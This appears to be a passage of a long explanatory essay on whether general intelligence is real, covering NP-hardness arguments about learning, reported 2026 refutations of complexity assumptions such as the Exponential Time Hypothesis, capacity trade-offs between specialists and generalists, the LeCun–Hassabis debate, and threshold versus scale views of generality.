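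The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of n-bit inputs with labels of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for every problem with quickly checkable answers. The reduction uses the supposed learner of human behaviour as such a method:

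1. Give the learner the samples, with the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh samples.
3. If the program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, answer that none does.

Guerzhoy objects that the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The original paper's main text describes the data as human behaviour, but its appendix requires the learner to work "regardless of the distribution".

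The proof needs this requirement. A learner that works only on human behaviour may fail on samples that no person would produce, in which case step 3 gives no reliable answer. Similarly, a parity learner can solve every parity box in 20 tests without being able to solve a cipher box. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels of ImageNet pictures" would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that classifying those pictures is intractable, although convolutional networks do it. It would even apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones.

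A defender could reply that people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that the task may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps or the program. If the data leave out a secret key, prediction may be impossible, but other people can't predict the enciphered message either, so a human-like system would need to use a cipher but wouldn't need to break one without the key.

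Guerzhoy doesn't claim to show that human behaviour is learnable. That would require a mathematical description of how people behave, which nobody has, and the lack of one is also an obstacle to repairing the proof. If NP-hard problems are intractable, the argument supports the conclusion that no efficient learner succeeds in every environment with a short and fast rule. This is good evidence for the scale view's claim about extreme generality, but it gives no estimate of the computation needed for human-level generality.

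Dean and Naibo (2024) made a similar argument about mathematics in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*. Because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, they concluded that settling open questions would remain inherently difficult for computers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model that solved 372 open problems (Lance Fortnow, *Open No More*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). The model solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it received, and the theorems about arbitrary statements still hold. But those theorems were a poor guide to the difficulty of the questions mathematicians actually ask.

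### What changed in October 2026

Most claims that a problem needs a lot of computation rest on assumptions. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that theorists lack the tools to prove strong lower limits on computing time without them. He accepted that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. Ten years later, several were disproved within a month of each other.

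The best known concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether some assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the best method known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or roughly 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables.

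The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. This left room for further improvement but limited it. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is 2 to the power of a constant times n·log log n/√(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any fixed c above zero, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps on large enough puzzles. Theorists write such a running time as 2^o(n).

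Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, and a computer-checked proof in Lean confirms the result.

Many other hardness results also lost their support. For example, the obvious way to find k people who all know one another in a network of n people is to check every group of k, which takes about nᵏ steps. The hypothesis implied that no algorithm could do much better in general. Fortnow points out that this may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer gives a reason to believe it.

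Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, lists two more failed assumptions in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Theorists had expected that finding three numbers in a list of n that sum to zero would take about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points would take about n³. Anthropic found algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first saves about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

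The 3-SAT algorithm saves no computation on puzzles of any practical size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's choice of parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, and no computer could store a larger puzzle. Engineers solve many large puzzles with programs that learn a new condition from each dead end. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever outperform these programs.

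The result also doesn't extend to every hard search. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, still take about 2ⁿ steps. Translating the problem into a 3-SAT puzzle adds so many variables that the new algorithm gives no advantage.

P versus NP remains open. The refutation does not affect the Ingenia theorem or the limit on speeding up Levin search, because both depend on NP-hardness. It also does not rule out pseudorandom generators, since an algorithm that is faster than exponential can still be far slower than polynomial.

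But NP-hardness by itself rules out only polynomial time. Theorists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many of these problems take exponential time, and they now need a weaker substitute. Gasarch suggests assuming that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(nᶜ) steps. If c were one half, 3-SAT puzzles with 10,000 variables would take more than about 2¹⁰⁰ steps to solve. Exhaustive search takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

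### A costly end that can move

Faster algorithms get their speed by exploiting structure. The structure that the new 3-SAT algorithm uses already existed in 1999, when it seemed reasonable to assume that no algorithm could gain so much from it. Finding a good algorithm proves that a learner can use a regularity with a given amount of computation, but decades of failing to find one do not prove that the regularity is unusable.

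The data requirements are more certain than the computational ones. Figures such as the 20 tests for a parity rule come from counting possibilities, so no algorithm can reduce them. Comparable proofs about computation are rare, although Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner with too little memory needs exponentially many random examples to learn a parity rule.

Even settling P versus NP might not establish which regularities take too much computation for a learner to use. Fortnow observes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. P could also differ from NP while practical programs handle all the cases anyone cares about. "Polynomial" describes how running time grows with problem size, but a learner with a fixed amount of computation faces particular problems of particular sizes.

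The scale view can accommodate this if it defines "infeasible" as "infeasible by any known method" and states a compute budget and date. A problem can then move along the scale when someone publishes an algorithm, even though neither the problem nor any existing learner has changed. The discoveries of October 2026 greatly changed the theoretical limits for 3-SAT but barely changed the practical ones, so they give little reason to revise the scale for learners with realistic compute budgets. They give more reason to doubt any argument that a broad learner must require too much computation because nobody has yet found a way to build one with less.

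## Do limited resources make every mind a specialist, humans included?

A learner with fixed resources has to divide them among its tasks, so each new task may leave less for the others. Koalas eat only gum leaves, while chimpanzees have at least 20 foraging techniques, which vary with local conditions. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) ask when limited capacity produces specialists like the koala. They doubt that the no-free-lunch theorems explain much here, because those theorems give all tasks equal weight, which doesn't hold in nature. They look instead at how much an agent can represent. For example, an agent that can hold only two symbols in memory can't detect the pattern in AABAAB, which requires remembering three.

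### One bit in a corridor

Turner and colleagues' simplest example is an agent that moves left or right along a row of cells to collect two rewards. If both rewards lie to the right, the agent can always move right and needs no information about its situation. If the rewards lie in opposite directions, it has to turn around after collecting the first. Its policy, the rule that links situations to actions, must then distinguish two situations, which takes one bit. With less than one bit, they argue, the agent can take only a single action, so it has to give up one of the rewards.

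But an agent without memory can also collect both rewards if it moves at random. Suppose the corridor has five cells with a reward at each end, and the agent starts in the middle. With one bit of memory, it collects both rewards in six steps. An agent that always moves right collects one reward in two steps but never the other. An agent that tosses a coin before every step also has no memory, but it reaches one end after 4 steps on average and the other after 20 more, if it loses a step whenever it walks into a wall. So an agent without memory can specialize in one reward and get it quickly, or collect both more slowly.

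### How much an agent can represent

The formal model uses rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compression that loses detail. It works as follows:

1. Take an agent with unlimited capacity. Record the best action in every state (a state is a complete situation, such as the agent's position and its current goal) and how often this agent visits each state.
2. Let a limited agent see only a label for each state. Several states can share a label, and chance can affect which label the agent sees. On average, the label may carry at most R bits of information about the state.
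3. In each state, compare the limited agent's action probabilities with the best ones. If there is a single best action and the limited agent takes it with probability p, the difference is log₂(1/p) bits.
4. Find the labelling that makes the average difference as small as possible. This smallest average is the distortion-rate function, D(R).

The complexity of a task, written R*, is the smallest capacity at which the distortion is zero. Suppose a goal lies one step up or one step down with equal probability. Always choosing correctly takes one bit, so R* = 1. An agent with no capacity does best by this measure if it moves up half the time, which gives a distortion of one bit. With half a bit of capacity, the distortion falls to half a bit, and the agent can choose the correct direction up to 89 per cent of the time.

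Turner and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward the limited agent loses. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the loss is at most √D(R) / (√2·(1 − γ)²), with D measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

The bound is very loose. If the up-or-down task repeats at every step and γ is 0.9, a perfect agent earns 10 in total and a coin-tossing agent earns 5. The formula allows a loss of up to 59, although no agent can lose more than 10. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become uninformative at low capacity. They suggest another formula for such cases, but it gives 71 here. The theorem still guarantees that an agent with enough capacity for a task loses nothing. Trade-offs arise when capacity is scarce, and the evidence for that case has to come from worked examples.

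### Two goals on nine squares

Those cases are three-by-three grids. The agent starts in the centre and can move up, down, left or right. On each trial, a goal worth one point appears in one of two fixed cells, and the agent's state includes which cell holds the goal. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are six ways to place two goals around the centre. In one condition the two goals were equally likely, and in the other, one goal appeared on 70 per cent of trials. Turner and colleagues calculated the best labelling at various capacities and compared the policies.

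| Position of the two goals | What happened when capacity was scarce |
| --- | --- |
| Opposite edges | The agent went to each with probability one half. One bit was almost enough for perfect play, and performance fell steeply below that. |
| Adjacent edges | It again went to each with probability one half. |
| A corner and the edge next to it | It favoured the nearer goal, and did so more strongly when that goal was also the commoner one. |
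| Adjacent corners | The task is more complex than opposite edges, but a very limited agent did better at it, because the two goals share part of the route. |
| Opposite corners | This was the most complex task, and the agent's movements came close to a random walk. |

Scarce capacity therefore produced specialists only when one goal was easier or more rewarding to pursue than the other. When the goals were equally exploitable, the agent adopted a compromise, which Turner and colleagues call a coverall strategy. As capacity fell, more states had to share a label. Performance suffered most when those states called for conflicting actions, so the damage didn't depend on complexity alone.

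However, the compromise depends partly on how the model scores policies. Suppose the goal is up on 70 per cent of trials and down on the rest, and the agent keeps no information about which. The agent scores best by moving up 70 per cent of the time, which reaches the goal on 58 per cent of trials. Always moving up would reach it on 70 per cent, but that policy's score is infinitely bad because it gives the right action zero probability whenever the goal is down. The score measures how closely a policy imitates the perfect agent. An agent that instead maximised how often it reached the goal would specialise completely here. When the goals are equally likely, the specialist and the coin-tosser both succeed on 50 per cent of trials, so success rate alone gives no reason to prefer the compromise.

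The model also measures capacity per decision. If 1,024 equally likely tasks each call for a different action, choosing the right one takes ten bits, and for about a million tasks it takes 20. By this measure, a very broad agent needs little more capacity than a narrow one. That seems to understate what a broad agent needs, because it must also learn and store a million pairs of tasks and actions. Turner and colleagues leave learning to future work. People's behaviour carries only about ten bits per second, in settings from laboratory tests to competitive video games, yet they can choose among a huge number of skills because most of what they know stays in memory until they need it.

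Based on their results, Turner and colleagues expect animals with small brains either to specialise or to use a coverall strategy, depending on how unequal their options are. They mention a familiar mosquito that specialises in humans and an African one that also feeds on cows, birds and lizards. Humans are unusual prey, partly because they are hairless, and this may have made specialising in them worthwhile. But some version of the model fits either mosquito, so such cases would test it only if someone measured the value of the different prey beforehand.

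### Other trade-offs

Breadth competes with other things besides memory. In *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) sort the trade-offs of natural and artificial minds by four properties: performance (producing the intended result), efficiency (doing so with few resources), robustness (continuing to work under disturbance), and flexibility (handling a range of inputs).

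They list the trade-off between generalists and specialists twice in their catalogue, because flexibility can reduce both performance and efficiency. They draw the performance trade-off as two curves over a range of inputs, one tall and narrow, the other lower and broader. Flexibility can also reduce robustness, so a system that handles more kinds of input may deteriorate faster under disturbance.

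The best-documented trade-off is between speed and accuracy, which researchers have observed in many species. In many models of decision-making, it arises because a mind collects noisy evidence one piece at a time. If each piece has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the right answer, a majority of 11 independent pieces is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But an animal that waits for 101 pieces before fleeing a predator may be caught.

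A system that wastes resources can improve at several tasks at once by using them better. Only a system that already makes the best use of its resources has to give something up to gain breadth. The loss can also be small, as it is for the learner that tries parity rules first and three-switch rules second.

A broad mind can also consist of narrow parts. Del Giudice and Crespi describe evolutionary simulations in which selection for connections that use few resources was enough to make a network divide into clusters, with few connections between them. These clusters can then specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AI models that send each input to a different subset of their parameters, and regard them as further evidence for specialisation. They expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will fall short of a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization".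 This exception makes the claim hard to refute, because any broad system that matched the specialists could count as a set of specialists, even though the system as a whole is not narrow.

### What selection can build in

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from evolution. Natural selection honed the skills people need to survive, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although for computers chess is easier than walking (Moravec's paradox). Selection does fit minds to regularities in their environments, but those regularities can be very specific or very abstract, and a mind fitted to specific ones is much narrower.

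Imagine animals that each live with one 20-switch box, in which the lamp always shows the parity of some subset of switches. If the subset stays the same for thousands of generations, selection can build it in, and the animals need no tests. If the subset changes every generation, an animal born with its parents' subset predicts half of the settings correctly, which is no better than guessing. Only the more abstract fact that some parity rule holds recurs, so selection favours animals that run the 20 tests and work out the subset for themselves. They are still specialists in parity, but they can handle 1,048,576 different boxes, nearly all of which their ancestors never met.

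If even the kind of rule changes, there may be little to build into an animal except a preference for simple rules and a habit of experimenting. These help only if the animal lives long enough to use what it learns. An animal that gets 25 chances in its life to predict the lamp gains very little from using 20 of them for tests.

Human infants fit this picture fairly well. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun describes how babies of about eight months throw one toy after another from a high chair and watch it fall. By ten months they have learned that objects fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them. Gravity has not changed in the history of life, so natural selection could perhaps have built in this knowledge. But babies appear to acquire it by experimenting, a habit that also works on things that did not exist when it evolved.

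*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 blog post, suggests that high performance across many domains may be much harder than people assume. A commenter replies that people mastered chemical engineering and programming before evolution had produced any specialist in them. This is good evidence that human abilities extend beyond the tasks that shaped them, though it doesn't show how far. Another commenter suspects that people learn a new field well only if they can translate it into terms their brains already work with, such as space or social relations. If so, the abstract regularities that evolution built into the brain also limit what people can easily learn.

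### LeCun against Hassabis

The question became a public dispute in December 2025, when LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because their brains lack the speed and memory to explore a large tree of possible moves.

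Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he called brains "extremely general", arguing that their architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 airliner with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

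Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026 and denied confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, while general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, means being able to adapt to any computable task. In their view, humans can do neither. Even if the brain is roughly a universal computer in principle, a person has finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

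They also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult to write. That is a fair point about how well humans perform at a given task, but weak evidence about how wide a range of tasks they can learn. A cheap chess computer beats nearly everyone but can't learn any other game, while someone who plays chess badly can pick up a new game in an afternoon. Echolocation, another of their examples, bears more directly on range, because bats do it well and people do it poorly even with practice.

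Both sides agree that a brain's resources are finite. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can learn with the time and memory it has. The scale view ties generality to what a system can do with limited resources. By that standard, Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a capacity in principle doesn't settle whether humans are general, but they still have to show that the sliver is narrow in some sense that matters.

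### Counting functions

They call the sliver tiny because of a counting argument that LeCun had already given in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres lead from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either active or inactive, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns of activity, a number with 301,030 digits. A recognition function answers yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions. (In the interview, LeCun gave this number as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns.) The visual cortex can compute only a tiny share of these functions, and LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

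The premise is correct regardless of the details of the brain. A system whose adjustable settings amount to B bits can compute at most 2ᴮ different functions. If each of the brain's hundred trillion or so connections stored ten bits, B would be about 10¹⁵. To compute every function of a million inputs, a system would need a B of about 10^301,030.

But a computer that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe would have a B of only about 10⁸⁰, so its share of the functions would also be practically zero. Since a koala, a person and that computer all get nearly the same score, the count can't show that people are specialised compared with anything else that exists. It does show that no physical system is completely general, which Hassabis had not disputed. LeCun uses the idea in this way in his conversation with Manyika.

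The result also depends on the number of inputs. Even a cheap computer can store the full list of answers for the box with 20 switches, so it can represent every possible rule. With about 270 switches, the list would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The more serious problem is that nearly all the functions in the count are noise, so no learner could predict the answers it hasn't seen. That inability is an odd reason to call a mind specialised, since every possible mind would share it.

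LeCun acknowledges that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity, but he also draws a comparison with physics. A gas has a temperature and a pressure, which obey simple laws, and an enormous amount of further detail about individual molecules, which physicists treat as entropy. He suggests that some of that detail may have strong structure that people can't perceive, which would be a real limitation.

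The argument therefore needs to count only functions with structure. Storage is then no longer the obstacle, because a brain with 10¹⁵ bits of storage can easily hold any program shorter than 1,000 bits, however many inputs the function has. A person may still fail to find the right program, or take too long to run it.

Even this smaller collection contains functions that no one can predict. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues against human generality using Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a fixed table of rules. The post says people would be pretty hopeless at predicting a complicated Turing machine picked at random. A commenter replies that nothing with limited computing power could do it. The lamp controlled by a cipher is similarly hard to predict for anyone without the key.

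Showing that humans are narrow in a sense that matters requires an example of a regularity that a learner with a feasible amount of computation can exploit and a human can't. LeCun proposes a possible example in the same interview.

### The scrambled optic nerve

Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that sent each fibre's signal to a different, randomly chosen place. The shuffle would stay the same for life, so no information would be lost. LeCun is confident that the child would never see nearly as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart.

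Nobody will run this experiment on people, but we can easily work out how a computer program would do. There are roughly 2^18,500,000 ways to shuffle a million fibres, too many to try. But neighbouring points in a picture usually have similar brightness, so the program can record which fibres tend to be active together and reconstruct the layout from that. This requires comparing about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of fibres, which is a large but feasible computation.

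A fixed shuffle of the pixels wouldn't change the performance of a transformer that treats every pixel separately, apart from random variation in training, because the transformer has to learn which pixels are neighbours anyway. So if LeCun is right about the cortex, there are learnable environments in which an artificial system succeeds and the human visual system fails. Human vision is narrower because it relies on built-in structure.

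But the example concerns only one part of the brain. A person who had grown up with the shuffled nerve and understood what had happened could use a computer to work out the shuffle, then wear goggles that rearranged the image to undo it. The person would then be able to see, even though their visual cortex was as specialised as before.

### Judging a system by how it adapts

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal for AI because they think "general" misdescribes both people and the machines worth building. They want a definition of advanced AI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They argue that a definition covering every computable task isn't feasible, and that one taking humans as the model of generality is inconsistent.

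Part of their case for infeasibility is that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. This holds only if every task needs its own share. The method of eliminating unknowns solves over a million different parity boxes with the same few lines of code, and the computation it needs does not increase with the number of boxes it could solve. Their other, stronger argument is that planning problems are intractable in the worst case, and that a system can avoid the worst case by restricting the environments and goals it deals with. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun gives the example of the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed in the 1950s to solve any problem that can be stated as a search with a way to check the answer. But most such searches take far too long, and the program ran into this difficulty.

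The new goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks they can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They think listing fixed skills is a mistake because the list would never end. To learn quickly, a system needs strong general assumptions about the world. They suggest it could get these by predicting parts of unlabelled data from other parts, and could then use the resulting model of the world to plan for tasks it has never practised.

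A system that could learn to outdo people at everything they do, and at other things, is an odd goal for opponents of generality, because it would have a wider range than most definitions of artificial general intelligence require. LeCun also says there is "no question" that machines will one day match humans in all domains, and that he disagrees with the word "general". Much of the disagreement is therefore about vocabulary. The rest is advice to engineers to concentrate resources on useful tasks and combine specialists where necessary.

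Learning speed is worth measuring because it separates a system that finds structure from one whose designers built it in. But the parity learner, which needs fewer tests than the three-switch learner, never masters a box with any other kind of rule. If a system never learns one of the tasks, its average learning time is infinite, so the measure also has to record which tasks it can learn at all. Goldfeder and colleagues mention the range of tasks a system can learn in their introduction, but their formal metric includes only speed. They also restrict the goal to tasks with "utility" and leave others to define that term. Two people who disagree about which tasks are useful may therefore rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

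### Paper, computers and institutions

Hassabis's examples of human generality, science and the 747, required writing, instruments and large organisations, so they are not achievements of single brains. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* accepts that people with computers, or in societies, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do. The example of the boxes with switches gives a rough idea of how much closer.

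Writing things down mainly gives a person more memory. To find a parity rule from random tests, a person has to keep track of about 20 equations, each with 20 switch positions and a lamp reading. Hardly anyone could do that in their head, but with a notebook, at one step per second, the few thousand steps of elimination take about an hour. Searching through all triples of switches takes up to 16 hours at the same pace. A computer that performs a billion steps per second finishes that search in less than a thousandth of a second, but trying every group of ten switches out of 1,000 would still take it far too long.

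A person with enough paper and time can carry out any program, which is the sense of "general" that Hassabis relies on. In practice, time limits which programs a person can finish. Someone who followed instructions at one step per second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which a computer running a billion steps per second would complete in two and a half seconds.

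Adding people does little to extend a blind search. Compared with one person performing one step per second for a year, eight billion people who divide the work perfectly perform about 2³³ times as many steps. Giving each of them a computer multiplies the steps by another 2³⁰, and continuing for 1,000 years multiplies them by another 2¹⁰. Each doubling lets Levin search find a program one bit longer, so together these extend its reach by 73 bits, about as much information as nine letters of text.

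Human progress has been greater than that because institutions don't search blindly. They keep what they find, so later members can start from it, and they can often check one step before taking the next. This can turn an impossible search into a series of manageable ones, as with the 300-bit program made of ten separate 30-bit parts. The 2014 post credits much of human power to this habit of building on the past, and notes that societies took a long time to get here.

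Institutions also let their members specialise. The post illustrates the benefits of this, and the difficulty of combining specialists, with a made-up scale that scores a mind's social, spatial and scientific ability from 0 to 100 and multiplies the three scores to get its power. If minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is the best choice even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. A social specialist and a spatial specialist who combined their abilities without any loss would score (100, 100, 5), a power of 50,000. But if they worked together badly and scored only (21, 21, 5), their power would be 2,205, less than either had alone.

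Combining specialists is easy when they all answer the same question. One commenter mentions the weighted majority algorithm, which gives every forecaster a weight, follows the side with more total weight, and halves the weight of each forecaster who was wrong. It needs no knowledge of the subject. If the best of 1,000 forecasters makes ten mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 48.

It is much harder when the specialists answer different questions. In the same discussion, someone gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. One adviser knows how to get money from royalty, another how to inspect ships and a third how to test a crew. None of them can tell the leader how much time to give each adviser, so the leader has to understand a little of all three subjects to decide. The post lists poor incentives and misunderstandings between people and computers among the usual explanations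 for institutions' blind spots, and raises the possibility that these are symptoms of a more general difficulty in making intelligence broad.

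## Is there a threshold that a mind either crosses or does not?

If a broad mind is a collection of specialized abilities, it can become broader by adding them one at a time, so its generality comes in degrees. Defenders of the threshold view think humans gained something else, a single ability to plan with any concept they can form. They think a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and that a mind without it works differently and can't gain it by adding more specialized abilities.

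### A planner that can use any model

The argument for a threshold starts from Turing-completeness, the ability in principle to carry out any computation. A machine that falls slightly short of it can't perform some computations, however fast it is, so at least one important ability is all-or-nothing. Defenders also suggest that there may be only one way to be general, by analogy with probability theory. A few reasonable requirements for consistent beliefs lead only to the ordinary laws of probability, so every mind that reasons well under uncertainty has to follow them.

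Defenders then divide general intelligence into two parts:

1. A way to build models of any environment, including environments unlike any the mind has met.
2. A planner that can take any of these models and work out what to do.

Hassabis's remark that brains can in principle learn anything computable is mainly about building models, whereas defenders of a threshold think other animals lack a planner. An animal that tries a new fruit learns from the taste both what the fruit is and whether to eat it again. Without a planner, an animal that could form the concept of the fruit without tasting it would have no rule for acting on that concept.

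People can plan from a description alone. Suppose someone forgot everything about noughts and crosses, heard the rules again, and had an hour to think before playing an opponent who moves at random. They would probably win most games. They could work out before playing that the centre is a good opening move, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while each corner lies on three and each remaining square on two.

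Defenders think any broad mind needs such a planner, because the world is too large to fit inside a mind in full detail. A mind has to work with summaries, treating a series of chess moves as a strategy or a crowd of traders as a market. Each kind of summary follows its own rules, so knowing the rules of grammar is little help with the rules of storytelling. A mind can't know in advance what rules the next kind will follow, so its planner has to be able to work with any rules. With such a planner, the mind can build new concepts out of its earlier ones without waiting for experience to correct each step.

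The change in mechanism may not affect behavior right away. People with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for many thousands of years before they built cities. A new planner may have few resources at first, and old habits may override it, so a mind just above the threshold could behave almost exactly like one just below. Defenders of a threshold expect a much shorter delay in AI if the system already has far more knowledge and computing power than the planner needs when it appears.

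This allowance makes the view hard to test. A sudden rise in ability would confirm it, while a slow rise could mean that the planner is present but weak. To distinguish a weak planner from no planner, researchers would have to find it inside the system, but nobody has described it precisely enough for them to recognise it.

### An important difference need not be a sharp one

The best evidence for the threshold view is the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans launch space probes and prove theorems, and chimpanzees do neither. Natural selection did not favour either skill directly. The two tasks look quite different, but people are probably better at both because of something the tasks share.

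This gap can matter even though no mind is perfectly general. Some problems defeat every mind, such as working out which long random string produced a given output of a secure one-way function, though a tiny program with the string built in can answer at once. Sceptics sometimes argue that minds therefore merely solve more problems or fewer, and conclude that nothing special separates humans from chimpanzees and that AI systems won't suddenly become more general. That conclusion commits the continuum fallacy, since a bald man and a long-haired one differ even though no single hair makes the difference.

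The reply is correct, but it shows that the difference is important, not that it is sharp. Bald people differ from people with full heads of hair, yet no threshold separates them. The human advantage may come from a bigger brain, improvements to old mental processes and several new ones, and evolution could have added these gradually. The scale view can accept all of this, because it claims only that there are intermediate cases between having general intelligence and lacking it.

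Language and culture are another possible explanation. Nobody can tell a chimpanzee the rules of a game, so it can't plan from them, however good its planner is. Humans also inherit thousands of years of other people's discoveries. Defenders of the threshold answer that language requires the planner, so the two explanations would be the same. Their critics see no need to add a planner to the explanation, since other animals also remember, experiment and learn by watching. The long delay before humans built cities fits both accounts equally well, because culture takes time to accumulate and a weak planner takes time to develop.

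A defender of the threshold, asked what the world would look like without one, predicted that animals' abilities would vary more, that people would generalise less well, and that some processes would be completely beyond human understanding. But people might not notice such processes, because a regularity they cannot detect looks like noise to them, as the cipher lamp's does to anyone without the key.

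### Any computer can pass the test

Very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Rule 110, a cellular automaton rule as short as rules 15, 30 and 54, is Turing-complete if the row of cells is long enough. So is a computer with a single instruction, given unlimited memory. Strictly speaking, no physical machine is Turing-complete, because every machine has finite memory. Among machines that would be Turing-complete with unlimited memory, the differences that matter are in speed, storage and the programs they run, and these are differences of degree.

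Defenders of a threshold can answer that Turing-completeness is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient, and that the real threshold is having a planner. But a planner that accepts any model is also easy to write. A short program can take the rules of any two-player board game and search through every possible continuation. In noughts and crosses, the players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, so the program plays perfectly after less than a second of computation.

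A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. Looking ten moves ahead, five by each side, means examining about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ sequences, which takes a month at a billion per second. Looking 20 moves ahead takes about 240 trillion years at the same rate. The program accepts the rules of either chess or noughts and crosses and uses the same mechanism for both, but its ability ranges from perfect to useless depending on how much computation the game requires.

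AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, meets both conditions in full, since it considers every computable environment and plans across all of them. But its computable versions need too much computation to be practical. Defenders of a threshold therefore need to add that the planner must find good plans with a feasible amount of computation. This keeps the threshold from being trivial, but the amount of computation needed is a matter of degree, and so is the range of models for which a planner can feasibly find a good plan.

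Some defenders accept much of this. They say that all minds with the planner are equally general but differ in speed, memory and knowledge, and that the planner is useful only to a mind that already has many models and rules of thumb. That position is coherent, but it means that two minds on the same side of the threshold can differ more in what they achieve than two minds on opposite sides.

### Steep growth without a jump

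Other critics agree that universality is binary but expect its causes to change smoothly. A mind's rules of thumb might gradually become more complex and more widely applicable until they let it build on its own concepts. A mind just past that point would still have nearly everything in common with one just short of it.

A simple model shows how ability could rise steeply under these conditions. Suppose each concept a mind works out leads it, on average, to r further concepts. If r is below 1, the expected total from one starting concept is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r).

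| Further concepts from each concept (r) | Total in the end |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a concept to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. Only r has changed, and it has changed smoothly, but someone who saw only the totals might think the mind had acquired a new mechanism.

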